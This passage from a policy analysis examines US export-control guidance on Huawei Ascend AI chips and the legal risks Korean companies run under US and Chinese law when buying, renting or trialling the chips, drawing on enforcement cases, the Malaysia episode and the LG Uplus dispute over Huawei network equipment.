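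The risk for software work is less clear. Freshfields lists systems integrators and software developers among the businesses the guidance could affect. A Korean developer paid to adapt a customer's AI model to Ascend would probably be servicing the chip under the broad reading that BIS officials have given in meetings. Lichtenbaum's objection to that reading would help the developer, who works on the model and might never touch the chip.

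### Renting Ascend capacity from a cloud

The rules are hardest to apply to cloud customers. Someone who rents computing time does not buy, store or transport a chip, so BIS would have to rely on the word "use". This became a practical issue when Huawei's cloud division opened its Ascend 950 service to foreign customers.

BIS has a good argument that GP10's ban on "use" can cover cloud customers. In ordinary English, a company that rents an entire Ascend server and trains a model on it is using the chips, and it knows which chips they are because it chose the service for them. GP10 lists "use" separately from "buy" and "store", which suggests that the ban extends to people who never own the item, and the guidance does not limit "use" to people at the same site as the hardware.

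A customer is unlikely to succeed in arguing that renting computers is not "use" under GP10. The EAR elsewhere define "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, and a renter at most operates the computers. But BIS wrote that definition for controls on technology. If it applied to GP10, a data centre that left all repairs to Huawei could claim that it was not using its own computers.

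BIS's treatment of cloud computing gives the customer a better argument. In advisory opinions going back to 2009, BIS said that selling access to computing power is not in itself an export of the computer. In November 2026, BIS issued a new rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a licence from whoever exports or transfers the chips to a data centre, knowing how it will use them. The remote customer does not have to apply. BIS (2026) presented the rule as "further aligning" the controls on remote access with those on physical shipments, which suggests that the two had not matched before. BIS could answer that all of this concerns exports, while GP10 also forbids use.

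BIS appears to have the stronger argument where the customer knowingly rents whole Ascend servers, but the question is unsettled. Hughes Hubbard and Freshfields discuss the exposure of data centres or cloud providers, but not that of their customers.

The case against a customer weakens as the customer gets further from the hardware. Many companies rent no servers and only send text to a model that the cloud provider runs. The provider chooses the chips and can change them at any time. Even a customer who knows that the provider has Ascend chips could reasonably argue that it uses the model and not the chip. Someone using a shopping or translation app built on that model normally doesn't know what hardware it runs on, so BIS could not easily show knowledge either.

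Customers of Huawei's own cloud face a second risk, unrelated to GP10. A Korean company that uploads American commercial software to a server run by Huawei could be supplying that software to a company on the Entity List, even though buying a service from Huawei does not itself require a licence. Open-source code that anyone can download generally falls outside the EAR. Customers of a Korean cloud provider that bought Ascend chips and runs them itself would not normally face this problem.

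### Would a customer trial be safe?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has promised not to take enforcement action against parties that obtain a chip "solely" for technical analysis or evaluation, but this does not make the activity lawful. The promise mentions only the party that obtains the chip, so a distributor that supplies a sample has no such assurance in the text. It would be odd, however, for BIS to punish the supplier of a test it tolerates.

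The wording of the allowance fits a laboratory that buys one Ascend card, measures its speed, memory bandwidth and power consumption, and then takes it apart. It fits a normal customer trial badly because it covers only a single chip. Before spending millions, a buyer wants to know whether its own models run reliably on many connected chips and whether its engineers can work with Huawei's software. The buyer could argue that running a real model is a form of evaluation and that BIS gave destructive testing only as an example. That argument might work for a short test on one card, but it would be much weaker for an eight-chip server and weaker still for a SuperPod of 1,024 chips. If the buyer served paying customers during the trial, the purpose would no longer be solely evaluation.

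Cloud testing fits the wording of the allowance no better, despite looking more cautious, because the tester never obtains a chip. Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* (2025) repeats the limits of the allowance without suggesting a wider reading. A company that wants to do more than bench-test a card would be safer asking BIS first.

### Fines and the loss of American goods

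Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can impose a civil penalty for each violation of up to $374,474 (originally $300,000, before an inflation adjustment in January 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a large system, the maximum would be twice the transaction value. If a SuperPod cost $50 million, an illustrative price, the maximum for that purchase would be $100 million. BIS might also treat financing or later use as separate violations.

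Wilful violations carry criminal fines of up to $1 million each and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. A Korean manager who stayed in Korea would be hard to prosecute, because the extradition treaty between South Korea and the United States generally covers only conduct that is a crime in both countries, and buying these chips is probably not a crime under Korean law. The manager would still risk prosecution when travelling to the United States.

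BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from taking part in transactions involving items subject to the EAR and bars others from supplying it with American exports. If BIS believes a violation is imminent, it can issue a temporary order without first hearing from the company.

A denial order did more damage to the Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE than a large financial penalty had. In March 2017 ZTE agreed to pay $892 million over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea, and it stayed in business. In April 2018 BIS imposed a denial order because ZTE had made false statements about disciplining the staff involved, and on 9 May ZTE told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its main operating activities had ceased.

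The Entity List works differently. Wiley notes that the US government can list a foreign company for acting against American national security or foreign policy interests even if the company has broken no rule. BIS gave a reminder of this power in a separate policy statement in May 2025, which mainly concerned companies that train AI models for Chinese customers, but the power is general. Under the EAR, BIS needs "specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable cause to believe a company is involved in such activity. Crowell & Moring compares the threat to a secondary sanction, which punishes foreigners for business outside American jurisdiction. A cloud customer could therefore be listed even if it won an argument about the word "use".

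Korean AI companies have a lot to lose because they can currently buy American chips fairly freely. The November 2026 rule introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but not South Korea. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI hub hopes rise*, argues that this could strengthen the country's position as a regional computing hub, though a shortage of electricity may hold it back. An operator on the Entity List would lose that advantage. Besides accelerators, it could lose access to American servers, network equipment and commercial software, and to foreign products subject to the EAR. This could do more damage than a one-off fine, because without replacement hardware and software updates the operator might be unable to keep its contracts with existing customers.

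### China's warning to companies that comply

A Korean company can also get into trouble with China for following the American guidance. On 15 May 2025 a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the guidance "unilateral bullying" and urged Washington to correct it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Urges BIS to Rescind Guidance Outlining Restrictions on Huawei Ascend Chips*. Six days later the ministry issued its warning under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips* (Wang, 2025) quotes the warning as applying to anyone "implementing or assisting in the enforcement" of the restrictions. Fortune (2025) reported that the dispute threatened a trade truce only days old, under which the United States had cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 145 to 30 per cent.

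The ministry made a threat in hedged language and did not announce a formal finding against anyone. In the translation given in Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War*, the American measures "may constitute discriminatory restrictions" and those who implement them "may be violating" the law.

Article 12 of China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids organisations and individuals to implement, or help implement, discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organisations. An injured Chinese party can sue for damages in a Chinese court. Rules from the same year let the commerce ministry issue prohibition orders against particular foreign measures. The ministry issued its first on 2 May 2026, against US sanctions on five Chinese refineries, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction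 Regulations* (2026). That order binds the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, regardless of their global policies. Companies can apply for an exemption, but violators face warnings, fines and orders to correct their conduct.

In April 2026 China added a broader regulation, State Council Order 835. Xinhua's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China* (2026) sets out how the government decides whether a foreign measure is improper. The government considers, among other things, whether the country that took the measure has an appropriate connection to the conduct it regulates, and may then announce its finding. No organisation or individual may carry out an improper measure or help to do so. Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for an exemption, but the article does not offer foreign ones the same option.

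Caixin Global (2026) says China's possible countermeasures range from asset freezes to trade bans. China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations to Systematize Framework Against Foreign Extraterritorial Overreach* (2026) also lists "anti-enforcement injunctions" and a "malicious entity list". In an earlier briefing, Debevoise (2026) noted that Order 835 adds to China's existing authority to retaliate against foreign companies that implement sanctions and similar measures.

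The BIS guidance would be an obvious candidate for a finding under Order 835, since it asserts American authority over a Chinese product used in a third country. The regulation lets affected organisations propose findings, so Huawei could propose one itself. But the first finding, on 15 May 2026, concerned a European Union investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security equipment. Neither that finding nor the refinery order mentions Ascend. China says it has been prudent in punishing foreign companies, and Debevoise agrees that it has done so sparingly so far. But China took only a month to use Order 835, compared with five years for its 2021 rules.

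A Korean company with Chinese operations is therefore most at risk when it explicitly presents a commercial choice as compliance with US measures. Chinese law does not oblige it to buy from Huawei, and if it prefers Nvidia for price, performance or software, it is not implementing an American measure. If it writes to Huawei that it cannot buy Ascend because of the BIS guidance, it gives Huawei evidence for a claim. Huawei would still have to show a loss, which is difficult without a contract. Cancelling a signed order because of the guidance is riskier, and so is a group-wide ban on Ascend that a Korean head office imposes on its Chinese subsidiary.

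### A Korean cloud operator under both laws

Suppose a Korean cloud operator wants to buy an Atlas 950 SuperPod with 1,024 chips from a local distributor. The operator runs Nvidia systems in other data centres and has a subsidiary in Shanghai.

Korean law does not appear to forbid the purchase. The main export control statute, the Foreign Trade Act, mostly covers strategic goods leaving Korea, and BIS guidance is not part of Korean law. South Korea has no blocking law like China's that would forbid the operator to follow the BIS guidance. Government customers may impose their own security requirements.

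Under US law, the risk begins during negotiations. The operator knows about the guidance and asks the distributor whether BIS authorized the chips' production. The distributor passes the question to Huawei and gets no useful answer. If the deal goes ahead, the distributor takes on risk by selling the chips, the operator by buying them and the bank by financing the purchase. The operator's daily use of the chips then adds to its risk. Separating the SuperPod from the Nvidia systems reduces the number of American products that come into contact with Ascend, but it does not reduce any of these risks.

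A SuperPod operator could lose access to American goods even if BIS never opened a case. Owning the system would not automatically prevent the operator from buying more Nvidia chips, but its suppliers might ask about it. Lichtenbaum suggests that American companies check whether covered Chinese chips are present in their customers' operations, and ask those customers to confirm that they comply with the EAR. A supplier that did not get a satisfactory answer could stop selling to the operator.

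The Shanghai subsidiary might also count as a Chinese company under the November 2026 rule, even though its parent is Korean, because the rule includes companies headquartered in China. The rule requires a licence for data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. If Ascend chips fall under the EAR, as BIS holds, 1,024 of them add up to about 7.5 million TPP, which is below the limit. But the rule combines data centres that are linked to share work. If the operator connected the SuperPod to its other sites and let Chinese customers use all the combined capacity, about 280 Nvidia H100 chips at those sites would take the total past 12 million.

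If the operator signs the contract, then takes legal advice and cancels, telling Huawei that it had to because of the American guidance, it reduces its legal risk in the United States, although BIS could still object to the negotiations and the order. In China, Huawei could sue over the lost sale, and the government could retaliate against the parent or its subsidiary. Debevoise lists restrictions on market access and on travel in and out of China among the possible consequences of breaking the blocking rules. The subsidiary has assets and staff within reach of Chinese courts and officials, so a judgment there could harm the parent.

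Even asking about licences carries some risk in China. Debevoise reports that Order 834, another regulation from April 2026, prohibits certain supply-chain investigations. The firm advises companies operating in China to avoid overly broad requests for information from business partners. The Korean parent would do better to ask its distributor in Seoul a narrow question than to have its Shanghai staff question Huawei.

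The operator can avoid most of the conflict by deciding whether to buy the SuperPod before it negotiates. If it has sound commercial reasons not to buy, it can decline on those grounds without breaking either country's law. If it wants to buy, only authorization from BIS would remove the risk under US law, and Huawei may not welcome a customer that asks the US government for permission to use its chips.

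## How Washington enforces its position and presses Korean buyers

BIS does not appear to have acted on its warning about Ascend chips. Since May 2025 it has fined several companies for other export violations, in one case over goods for Huawei and in another over work done in South Korea, but no known case concerns a customer who used an Ascend chip. US officials have relied instead on the warning itself and on public remarks. In earlier disputes over Huawei in Korea, they also lobbied in private.

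### The warning and its softer version

On 13 May 2025, Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip ‘Anywhere’ Breaks Its Rules* (2025) reported a claim by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violates US export controls. BIS soon dropped the claim. The current version of its press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), refers only to "alerting industry to the risks" of advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models.

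The change did not satisfy Beijing. On 19 May, Chinese officials accused the United States of undermining the consensus from trade talks in Geneva, according to Lim's *The U.S. is targeting Huawei’s AI chips* (2025).

Commerce officials seem to have said little in public since then about Ascend chips outside China. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year and would deliver most of them within China. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) quotes his warning against "a false sense of security", since China was catching up quickly. If Kessler's figures were right, BIS had few foreign users to pursue in 2025. Supply has probably grown since. Epoch AI estimates about 320,000 chips in 2026 for the 950DT alone.

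### Cases that come close

Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) covers BIS's work from January 2025 to June 2026. The law firm mentions the Ascend guidance, but none of the penalties it describes concerns the use of an Ascend chip. Press reports from later in 2026 on BIS's enforcement don't mention such a case either. BIS normally keeps investigations confidential until it charges a company or settles with it, so an investigation into Ascend use could be under way.

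Three of the penalties Miller Chevalier describes still matter to a Korean buyer, because in those cases BIS used parts of the argument it would need against an Ascend user.

In June 2026 BIS fined the German manufacturer Bosch about $36 million under a foreign direct product rule. Two of its German subsidiaries had made sensors and automotive software in plants that used equipment derived from American technology. Bosch knew that Huawei or its affiliates would receive these products, so it needed American licences for goods made in Germany. BIS blamed the violations partly on a compliance team too small to deal with the rule when it appeared in 2020. The Justice Department declined to bring criminal charges, citing Bosch's self-disclosure and cooperation.

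BIS used GP10 in July 2025 against Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software. Cadence's lawyers had noticed signs that a Chinese customer was really the National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List, and worked to drop it. Cadence then exported to another organisation linked to that customer, and BIS treated those exports as GP10 violations. The company's combined civil and criminal penalties came to $140 million. BIS's use of what the lawyers knew is uncomfortable for Korean companies, because a legal memo about the Ascend guidance, written to help a company decide, could later serve as evidence of what it knew.

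The largest of the three penalties involved South Korea directly. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million. The companies had moved the assembly and testing of some machines to South Korea after BIS put a customer on the Entity List, and had continued supplying that customer without a licence. Their compliance staff had wrongly concluded that this work made the machines Korean products. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the value of the transactions, and the second highest in BIS's history.

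All three companies were suppliers, so BIS could base its case on their own exports. A Korean company that buys Ascend chips would be a customer, and BIS would have to rely on a violation that Huawei and its manufacturer had already committed in China. The three cases suggest that BIS would be unlikely to spare a company because it is foreign or ignore work done in South Korea, but they give much less indication of whether the presumption against Ascend would survive a challenge.

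BIS has not visibly used the Entity List against Ascend customers either. It added 143 organisations to the list in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026, according to Miller Chevalier. In October 2026 the United States did block two electronic devices containing Huawei chips from its market. Edaily's *美, 화웨이 칩 탑재 기기 판매 차단…中 반도체 규제 첫 적용* (2026) describes this as the first use of a new measure against products with important Chinese components, including those from other manufacturers. A Korean electronics company that exports to the United States would have to consider the measure when choosing components, but it does not apply to a data centre in Seoul.

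### Deterrence without a penalty

In March 2022, BIS published a warning list of aircraft in Russia, and within weeks it showed that it meant the warning by issuing denial orders against Aeroflot and other Russian airlines. BIS has not followed its Ascend guidance with similar action, and each year without a case makes it easier for a buyer to believe that BIS will leave ordinary customers alone.

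The lack of cases has several possible explanations. The warning may have worked, so that few companies outside China installed Ascend. Huawei may have had too few chips to export, as Kessler's figures suggest. BIS may also have lacked the staff or political backing to look for users. The reason matters to a company buying in 2026. If it was a chip shortage, for example, the company can infer almost nothing from the lack of cases about what BIS will do once Huawei starts selling abroad in volume.

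There is good evidence that BIS is short of staff. At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on 14 July 2026, Kessler called his enforcement unit overburdened, and members of both parties complained about gaps in enforcement and the stalled Entity List, according to Legis1. Congress had already given BIS an extra $44 million for enforcement in the 2026 budget year. For 2027, BIS requested an increase of $215 million, which Miller Chevalier says would more than double the enforcement team.

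The criticism grew sharper in November. A Reuters report in The Korea Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), described the Commerce Department as rushing to look tough after reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for delays, saying in The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026) that other departments had wanted for months to put Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner, on an export control list. If Commerce was slow to deal with smuggled Nvidia chips, it may not give priority to a Chinese server in Korea. But pressure to show results might also make such a server an attractive target, especially if the buyer had announced the purchase.

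The warning can deter a company even if it thinks a penalty is unlikely. If a SuperPod would save an operator $20 million compared with an Nvidia system, but losing access to American goods would cost it $1 billion, a 2 per cent chance of that loss would cancel out the saving. These figures are illustrative, but many large Korean companies face a similar imbalance. BIS generally has five years from a violation to bring a case, so a purchase made while it was paying little attention could still lead to a penalty later.

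The timing of enforcement may depend on Washington's relations with Beijing. Miller Chevalier observes that the US government increasingly used export controls as a tool of foreign policy in 2025 and 2026. In late 2025, for instance, trade negotiations with China led BIS to suspend a rule extending the Entity List to companies majority-owned by listed ones. Washington could likewise leave its guidance on Ascend unenforced during a truce and enforce it when the truce ends. A Korean buyer has no influence over that and would still own the hardware at that point.

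### Malaysia's withdrawn announcement

Malaysian officials backed away from Ascend within days of the guidance, without any legal case. On 19 May 2025 Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, launched the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure project. In prepared remarks, Teo said Malaysia would be the first country to activate a class of Ascend servers "at national scale" and would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026. A Malaysian company, Skyvast, would run the first cloud, which would host a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Teo said eight Ascend chips powered this initial cloud, according to Developing Telecoms.

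David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded on X: "As I've been warning, the full Chinese stack is here." A stack is all the hardware and software needed to run AI. He said the administration was scrapping the Biden-era limits on chip sales to countries such as Malaysia "just in time". The next day Teo's office retracted the remarks about Huawei without explanation, according to *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025), a Bloomberg report in Free Malaysia Today.

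Malaysia's trade ministry went further on 21 May, saying that the government had not developed, endorsed or coordinated the project and that Malaysia would comply with all applicable export control laws. The Star's *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies* (2025) also quotes the ministry reaffirming Malaysia's "sovereign right" to make its own policies. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none.

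Malaysia already had a lot to lose from a national project built on Huawei chips, so American officials did not need to threaten anyone with GP10. At the time, Oracle and other US companies were planning huge data centres there and wanted to fill them with Nvidia chips. The Trump administration was also drafting new chip controls for countries it suspected of passing American hardware to China, including Malaysia, and had been urging Malaysian officials to stop such shipments.

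American pressure is the most likely explanation for the retreat, but the evidence is circumstantial. No Malaysian official said that Washington had asked for it, and Sacks's post defended American policy without threatening Malaysia. Alternatively, Teo may have presented a private company's project as a national one before other ministries had approved it. The trade ministry's statement that such a project would need legal and reputational checks fits both explanations.

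It is also unclear how much changed. The government withdrew its support, but Bloomberg could not establish whether the project would continue. Teo's claim about eight working Ascend chips is hard to reconcile with Huawei's denial of any sales, though both could be true if Skyvast had obtained the chips through an intermediary or from another country. Huawei didn't give up on Malaysia either. Korean press reports in December 2025 mentioned a launch planned there for 2026.

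Malaysia distanced itself from Huawei but still faced American restrictions later. BIS introduced a licence requirement for Malaysia in November 2026, which reflects the risk that companies there would divert American chips to China, a separate issue from Ascend. For Korean companies and officials, avoiding Huawei may therefore prevent one dispute with Washington, but it does not guarantee access to American chips.

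Similar pressure might work less well on a Korean data centre operator. Teo had announced a national project and had to answer for it in public, whereas a private company could buy a few Ascend servers without telling anyone, so officials would not know to object. But quiet purchases would not help Huawei much, because it needs well-known customers to persuade others.

### LG Uplus and Huawei, 2013 to 2023

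The Commerce Department, the State Department, the US embassy in Seoul and the House China committee do not appear to have reacted publicly to Huawei's Korean plan, either after December 2025 or after the ETNews report of July 2026. There may still have been private pressure, which is how an earlier dispute over Huawei in Korea began.

In 2013 LG Uplus chose Huawei as a supplier for its LTE network. That November Robert Menendez and Dianne Feinstein, the Democratic chairs of the Senate foreign relations and intelligence committees, wrote to the secretaries of state and defence and the director of national intelligence. According to an AFP report carried by SecurityWeek, they requested an assessment of the security threat and asked whether the administration had discussed "network integrity" with South Korea.

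The Korean government at first treated the contract as an ordinary business matter. Hürriyet Daily News' *US concerned over South Korean telecom* quotes Lee Dong-ho, a telecoms official at the science ministry, as saying that Huawei was following local regulations, that Korea had its own systems for detecting security breaches and that the ministry had no plan to examine the deal. A Korean government source later confirmed to the JoongAng Daily that the United States had "made an issue" of the contract, according to Fierce Network's *US pressures Korea on Huawei-LG deal*.

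The two governments settled the matter privately, according to a Wall Street Journal article of 14 February 2014 reposted by Strategic Study India (2014). American officials had told their Korean counterparts that Huawei's equipment could enable spying on communications between the allies and on networks used by US forces. The Pentagon had also begun reviewing how the contract would affect those forces. South Korea then agreed to keep sensitive government communications off Huawei equipment, and not to use the equipment at US bases or connect it to them. LG Uplus could otherwise go ahead with the contract.

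American officials had kept their objections private because the Obama administration did not want to appear to influence an ally's commercial decisions. A State Department spokeswoman acknowledged that the United States had expressed concerns but said the decisions "were made by the Republic of Korea and the Republic of Korea alone".

The dispute returned with fifth-generation (5G) networks. LG Uplus again used Huawei, alongside Samsung, Nokia and Ericsson, and insisted that the equipment was secure. Replacing Huawei would have been expensive because early 5G networks relied on the existing LTE network for some functions, so new equipment had to work with the operator's existing equipment. Kim Jong-ki, a researcher at a Korean industrial policy institute, warned in The Morung Express' *Huawei's 5G equipment pose no security risk* that a sudden switch would cost LG Uplus money and delay its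 5G plans.

The Trump administration was less discreet by May 2019. That month the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo reported that a State Department official had privately told a Korean counterpart that LG Uplus should "not be allowed to serve in sensitive areas in South Korea". The official also wanted Huawei out of the country eventually. LG Uplus shares fell 6 per cent on the morning of the report, while the Korean market as a whole fell 0.4 per cent, according to The Daily Star's *US urges S Korea to reject Huawei goods, citing security risks*.

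In June 2019 Harry Harris, the American ambassador, urged Korean companies at a technology forum in Seoul to choose a "trustworthy system provider" for 5G. President Moon Jae-in's office replied by playing down the security concerns, according to Aju Daily's *Presidential official plays down security concerns about Huawei equipment*. Seoul had reasons to avoid the dispute, as CSIS's *South Korea's Growing 5G Dilemma*, a 2020 analysis by John Hemmings and Sungmin Cho, cites reports that Chinese officials had warned Samsung and SK Hynix not to block trade with Huawei.

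LG Uplus did give way on service to US forces in Korea. The Investor reported that the company had decided to diversify its equipment suppliers, which would give those forces a service free of the alleged security threats. An executive in the network equipment industry said the US ban on Huawei had sped up the change, although LG Uplus described it as part of its preparations for network emergencies.

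In July 2020 Robert Strayer, a deputy assistant secretary of state, named LG Uplus in a public briefing and urged it to move to "trusted vendors". Kim (2020) noted that switching would be costly for the company. Baek reported from the same briefing that the US government offered no help with the bill (*US State Department Urges Replacement of Huawei Equipment, Mentions LGU+*). American officials meanwhile praised LG Uplus's two rivals, SK Telecom and KT, as "clean" operators, even though The Investor had found both using Huawei devices in their backbone networks, the main lines that carry traffic between cities.

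The Korean science minister answered that companies would decide for themselves, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Minister of Science and ICT*. That October, the State Department also warned of legal risks in doing business with Huawei, according to the newspaper's *US Pressure on South Korea to Exclude Huawei*. By the end of the month, the department had softened its tone somewhat, accepting that the choice was Korea's but still describing Huawei as a matter of trust, according to the newspaper's *USA Says "Respecting Korea's Decision to Use Huawei"*.

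In December 2023, ten years after the senators' letter, LG Uplus was still the only Korean operator with Huawei 5G equipment, according to The Korea Times (2023). Balian Wang, who announced the Ascend plan two years later, called LG Uplus one of Huawei's "important global clients".

### How far the precedent applies

With Ascend, Seoul may again leave the decision to private companies. LG Uplus withstood a decade of American complaints, so political pressure alone might not stop a determined Korean buyer.

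Ascend buyers are in a very different legal position from LG Uplus, because a company that runs an Ascend server has to worry that BIS will treat the company itself as the violator. Huawei was not on the Entity List in 2013, and even after BIS added it in 2019, American officials did not claim that LG Uplus was probably breaking US law by running its network. The rule that BIS announced in May 2020 to cut Huawei off from chips made with US technology put the legal burden on Huawei's suppliers. CSIS describes how Britain and Canada turned away from Huawei soon afterwards. An operator that kept its Huawei equipment faced political trouble and possible supply problems, but no presumption that it was violating GP10.

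This also makes a compromise harder. The American objection to LG Uplus concerned spying, so the governments could address much of it by sending sensitive communications over other equipment. Under GP10, the problem is how Huawei obtained the chip. Keeping a SuperPod away from US bases and government data might ease the Pentagon's concerns, but the chip would still lack the required licence. BIS would have to authorize or tolerate its use.

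LG Uplus also had a strong commercial reason to resist, because leaving Huawei meant replacing or adapting a network it had already paid for. Most Korean companies considering Ascend have no Ascend systems to protect, so they can give in to American pressure simply by not placing an order.

### American systems for allies, Nvidia chips for China

While BIS warns foreign companies away from Huawei, the US government also wants them to buy American systems. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for exporting the "full AI technology stack", from hardware to applications and standards, to countries willing to join an American AI alliance, according to Miller Chevalier. An executive order that month directed the Commerce Department to set up a programme in which groups of companies propose complete export packages of chips, models, software and security measures. The government can support the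 packages it selects with financing and diplomacy.

Sacks had argued for this approach before the plan appeared. He thought the United States had limited time to establish itself in markets such as Southeast Asia and the Middle East before Huawei caught up with Nvidia. In May 2025 the administration announced deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia that Bloomberg thought could involve more than a million advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD. The shipments still needed licences.

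The Ascend warning supports this sales campaign by making the main Chinese alternative riskier. Lichtenbaum says the guidance is meant to deter companies from using advanced Chinese chips instead of American ones, because the two countries are competing over AI. A Korean customer could reasonably conclude that Washington is protecting its own suppliers as well as enforcing its export rules.

US policy on sales to China strengthens that suspicion. In the press release announcing the Ascend guidance, Kessler promised to share American AI with trusted countries while "keeping the technology out of the hands of our adversaries". The month before, the administration had restricted Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia expected the restriction to cost it $5.5 billion. But Trump later said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to "approved customers" in China if the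 United States received 25 per cent of the profits, according to MeriTalk. BIS relaxed its licensing policy in January 2026, and the first official confirmation that H200s were being shipped to China came at the hearing in July.

With a licence, a Chinese company can buy an American chip, Nvidia's H200, that is much more powerful than the Huawei chip Korean companies are warned not to use. The H200 scores about 15,800 on TPP, the US government's measure of chip performance, roughly twice as much as an Ascend 950. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that the 950PR still lagged behind Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022.

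Critics in Washington mostly attack the Nvidia sales rather than the warning. At a House hearing in January 2026, Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation. Lawmakers called on the administration to reverse its decision, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The House China Select Committee (2025) had already argued in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that export controls were holding Huawei back. The committee called the planned Ascend 910D a step backward from the 910C and said Huawei had been able to meet Chinese demand only by illegally obtaining chips from Taiwan. The claim about Taiwan would help BIS make a GP10 case over the 910C, but would help much less with the 950, whose processor apparently comes from SMIC.

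The administration responds that it controls the Nvidia sales. Trump said they would take place under conditions that protected national security, and the White House's top technology adviser defended them at the January hearing. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* lists independent security testing in the United States among the requirements. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued against tight controls on commercial grounds, saying they encourage China to develop its own chips.

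The two policies are legally compatible, because an approved H200 sale has a US licence and BIS presumes that Ascend chips were produced without one. Both also serve industrial policy by helping American chipmakers keep customers who might otherwise turn to Huawei. They are harder to reconcile on security grounds. If the government can manage the danger of selling H200s to Chinese companies, it is not obvious why a Korean company endangers American security by running a weaker chip. One possible answer is that foreign sales would give Huawei money and experience to improve its products, but this argument is as much about competition as security.

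The limits on sales to China were unclear again by November 2026. Bessent said Trump had made clear that China should not get Nvidia chips above the H100, although the H200 has the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory. Three days later the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its rule on remote access to advanced chips. It also threatened countries that tolerate evasion of the rule with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status under US export controls. Those threats do not concern Ascend, but they give Washington a way to press governments as well as companies, and a Korean buyer might hear the American objections from its own government.

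## What ties Seoul to US chip policy, and what pulls the other way

The South Korean government does not appear to have taken a public position on Ascend. No ministry is known to have banned the chips, approved them or advised buyers on them, either after Huawei Korea set out its plan in December 2025 or after the ETNews report of July 2026. Companies have to infer what Seoul would tolerate from how officials have treated other Chinese technology and from what the government could lose in Washington and Beijing.

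### What ministers and lawmakers have said

The industry ministry, which handles export controls, held its first "trade security dialogue" on 28 April 2026 with ten chip, AI and quantum companies and their trade associations. According to ETNews, officials briefed them on US export control bills and China's new supply-chain rules. Yang Ki-wook, the official in charge of resource security, promised to put the national interest first. The ministry also planned a hotline for urgent cases. These measures were meant for exporters worried about breaking foreign rules. A Korean importer of Chinese accelerators could presumably use the hotline too, but the ministry has not said what advice it would give.

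The science ministry oversees telecoms and promotes AI data centres, and lawmakers question it every October in the National Assembly's annual audit of the government. In the 2025 audit, Kim Jang-gyeom, a conservative member of the science committee, linked Huawei's network equipment to security weaknesses and urged Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung to consider phasing it out, according to FnNews' *U.S. expands sweeping controls to Huawei subsidiaries* (2026). His remarks concerned telecoms equipment and came two months before Huawei Korea announced its plan for Ascend.

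Press accounts of the 2026 audit describe concerns other than Huawei's chips, even though the company was showing its Atlas 850E at a Seoul trade fair that same week in October. 박 (2026), in *해킹책임 묻고 AI예산 따졌지만…과방위 국감 남은 쓴맛*, sums up the science committee's audit as an inquiry into hacking incidents and the AI budget. At its closing session on 23 October, members asked about a flaw in the web language PHP, an alleged cover-up of a hack at LG Uplus, 5G and tax breaks for data centres, as 안 and 서 (2026), in *[종합] PHP 취약점부터 5G·AIDC까지⋯과방위, ICT 현안 집중 점검*, reported. The industry committee argued about a planned chip cluster in the south-west, a Pacific trade pact and energy policy, according to 김 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 호남 반도체 '졸속 추진' 논란…CPTPP 가입·에너지 정책도 질타(종합)*.

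Chinese technology did come up, as competition for Korean industry. On 6 October a ruling-party lawmaker had two Chinese humanoid robots walk into the hearing room and asked the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, how many Chinese companies make such robots. 안 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 국감장에 등장한 中 휴머노이드…배경훈 "피지컬AI 생태계 경쟁력 만들 것* reports that Bae did not know the number, which the lawmaker put at 160, and promised to make Korea's industry more competitive.

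President Lee Jae Myung came closest to a general answer in a speech in Washington in August 2025, when he said South Korea could no longer rely on the United States for security while relying on China for its economy, and could not act against basic American policy. He also said the country had to manage its relations with a neighbour as close as China, though neither remark was about Huawei.

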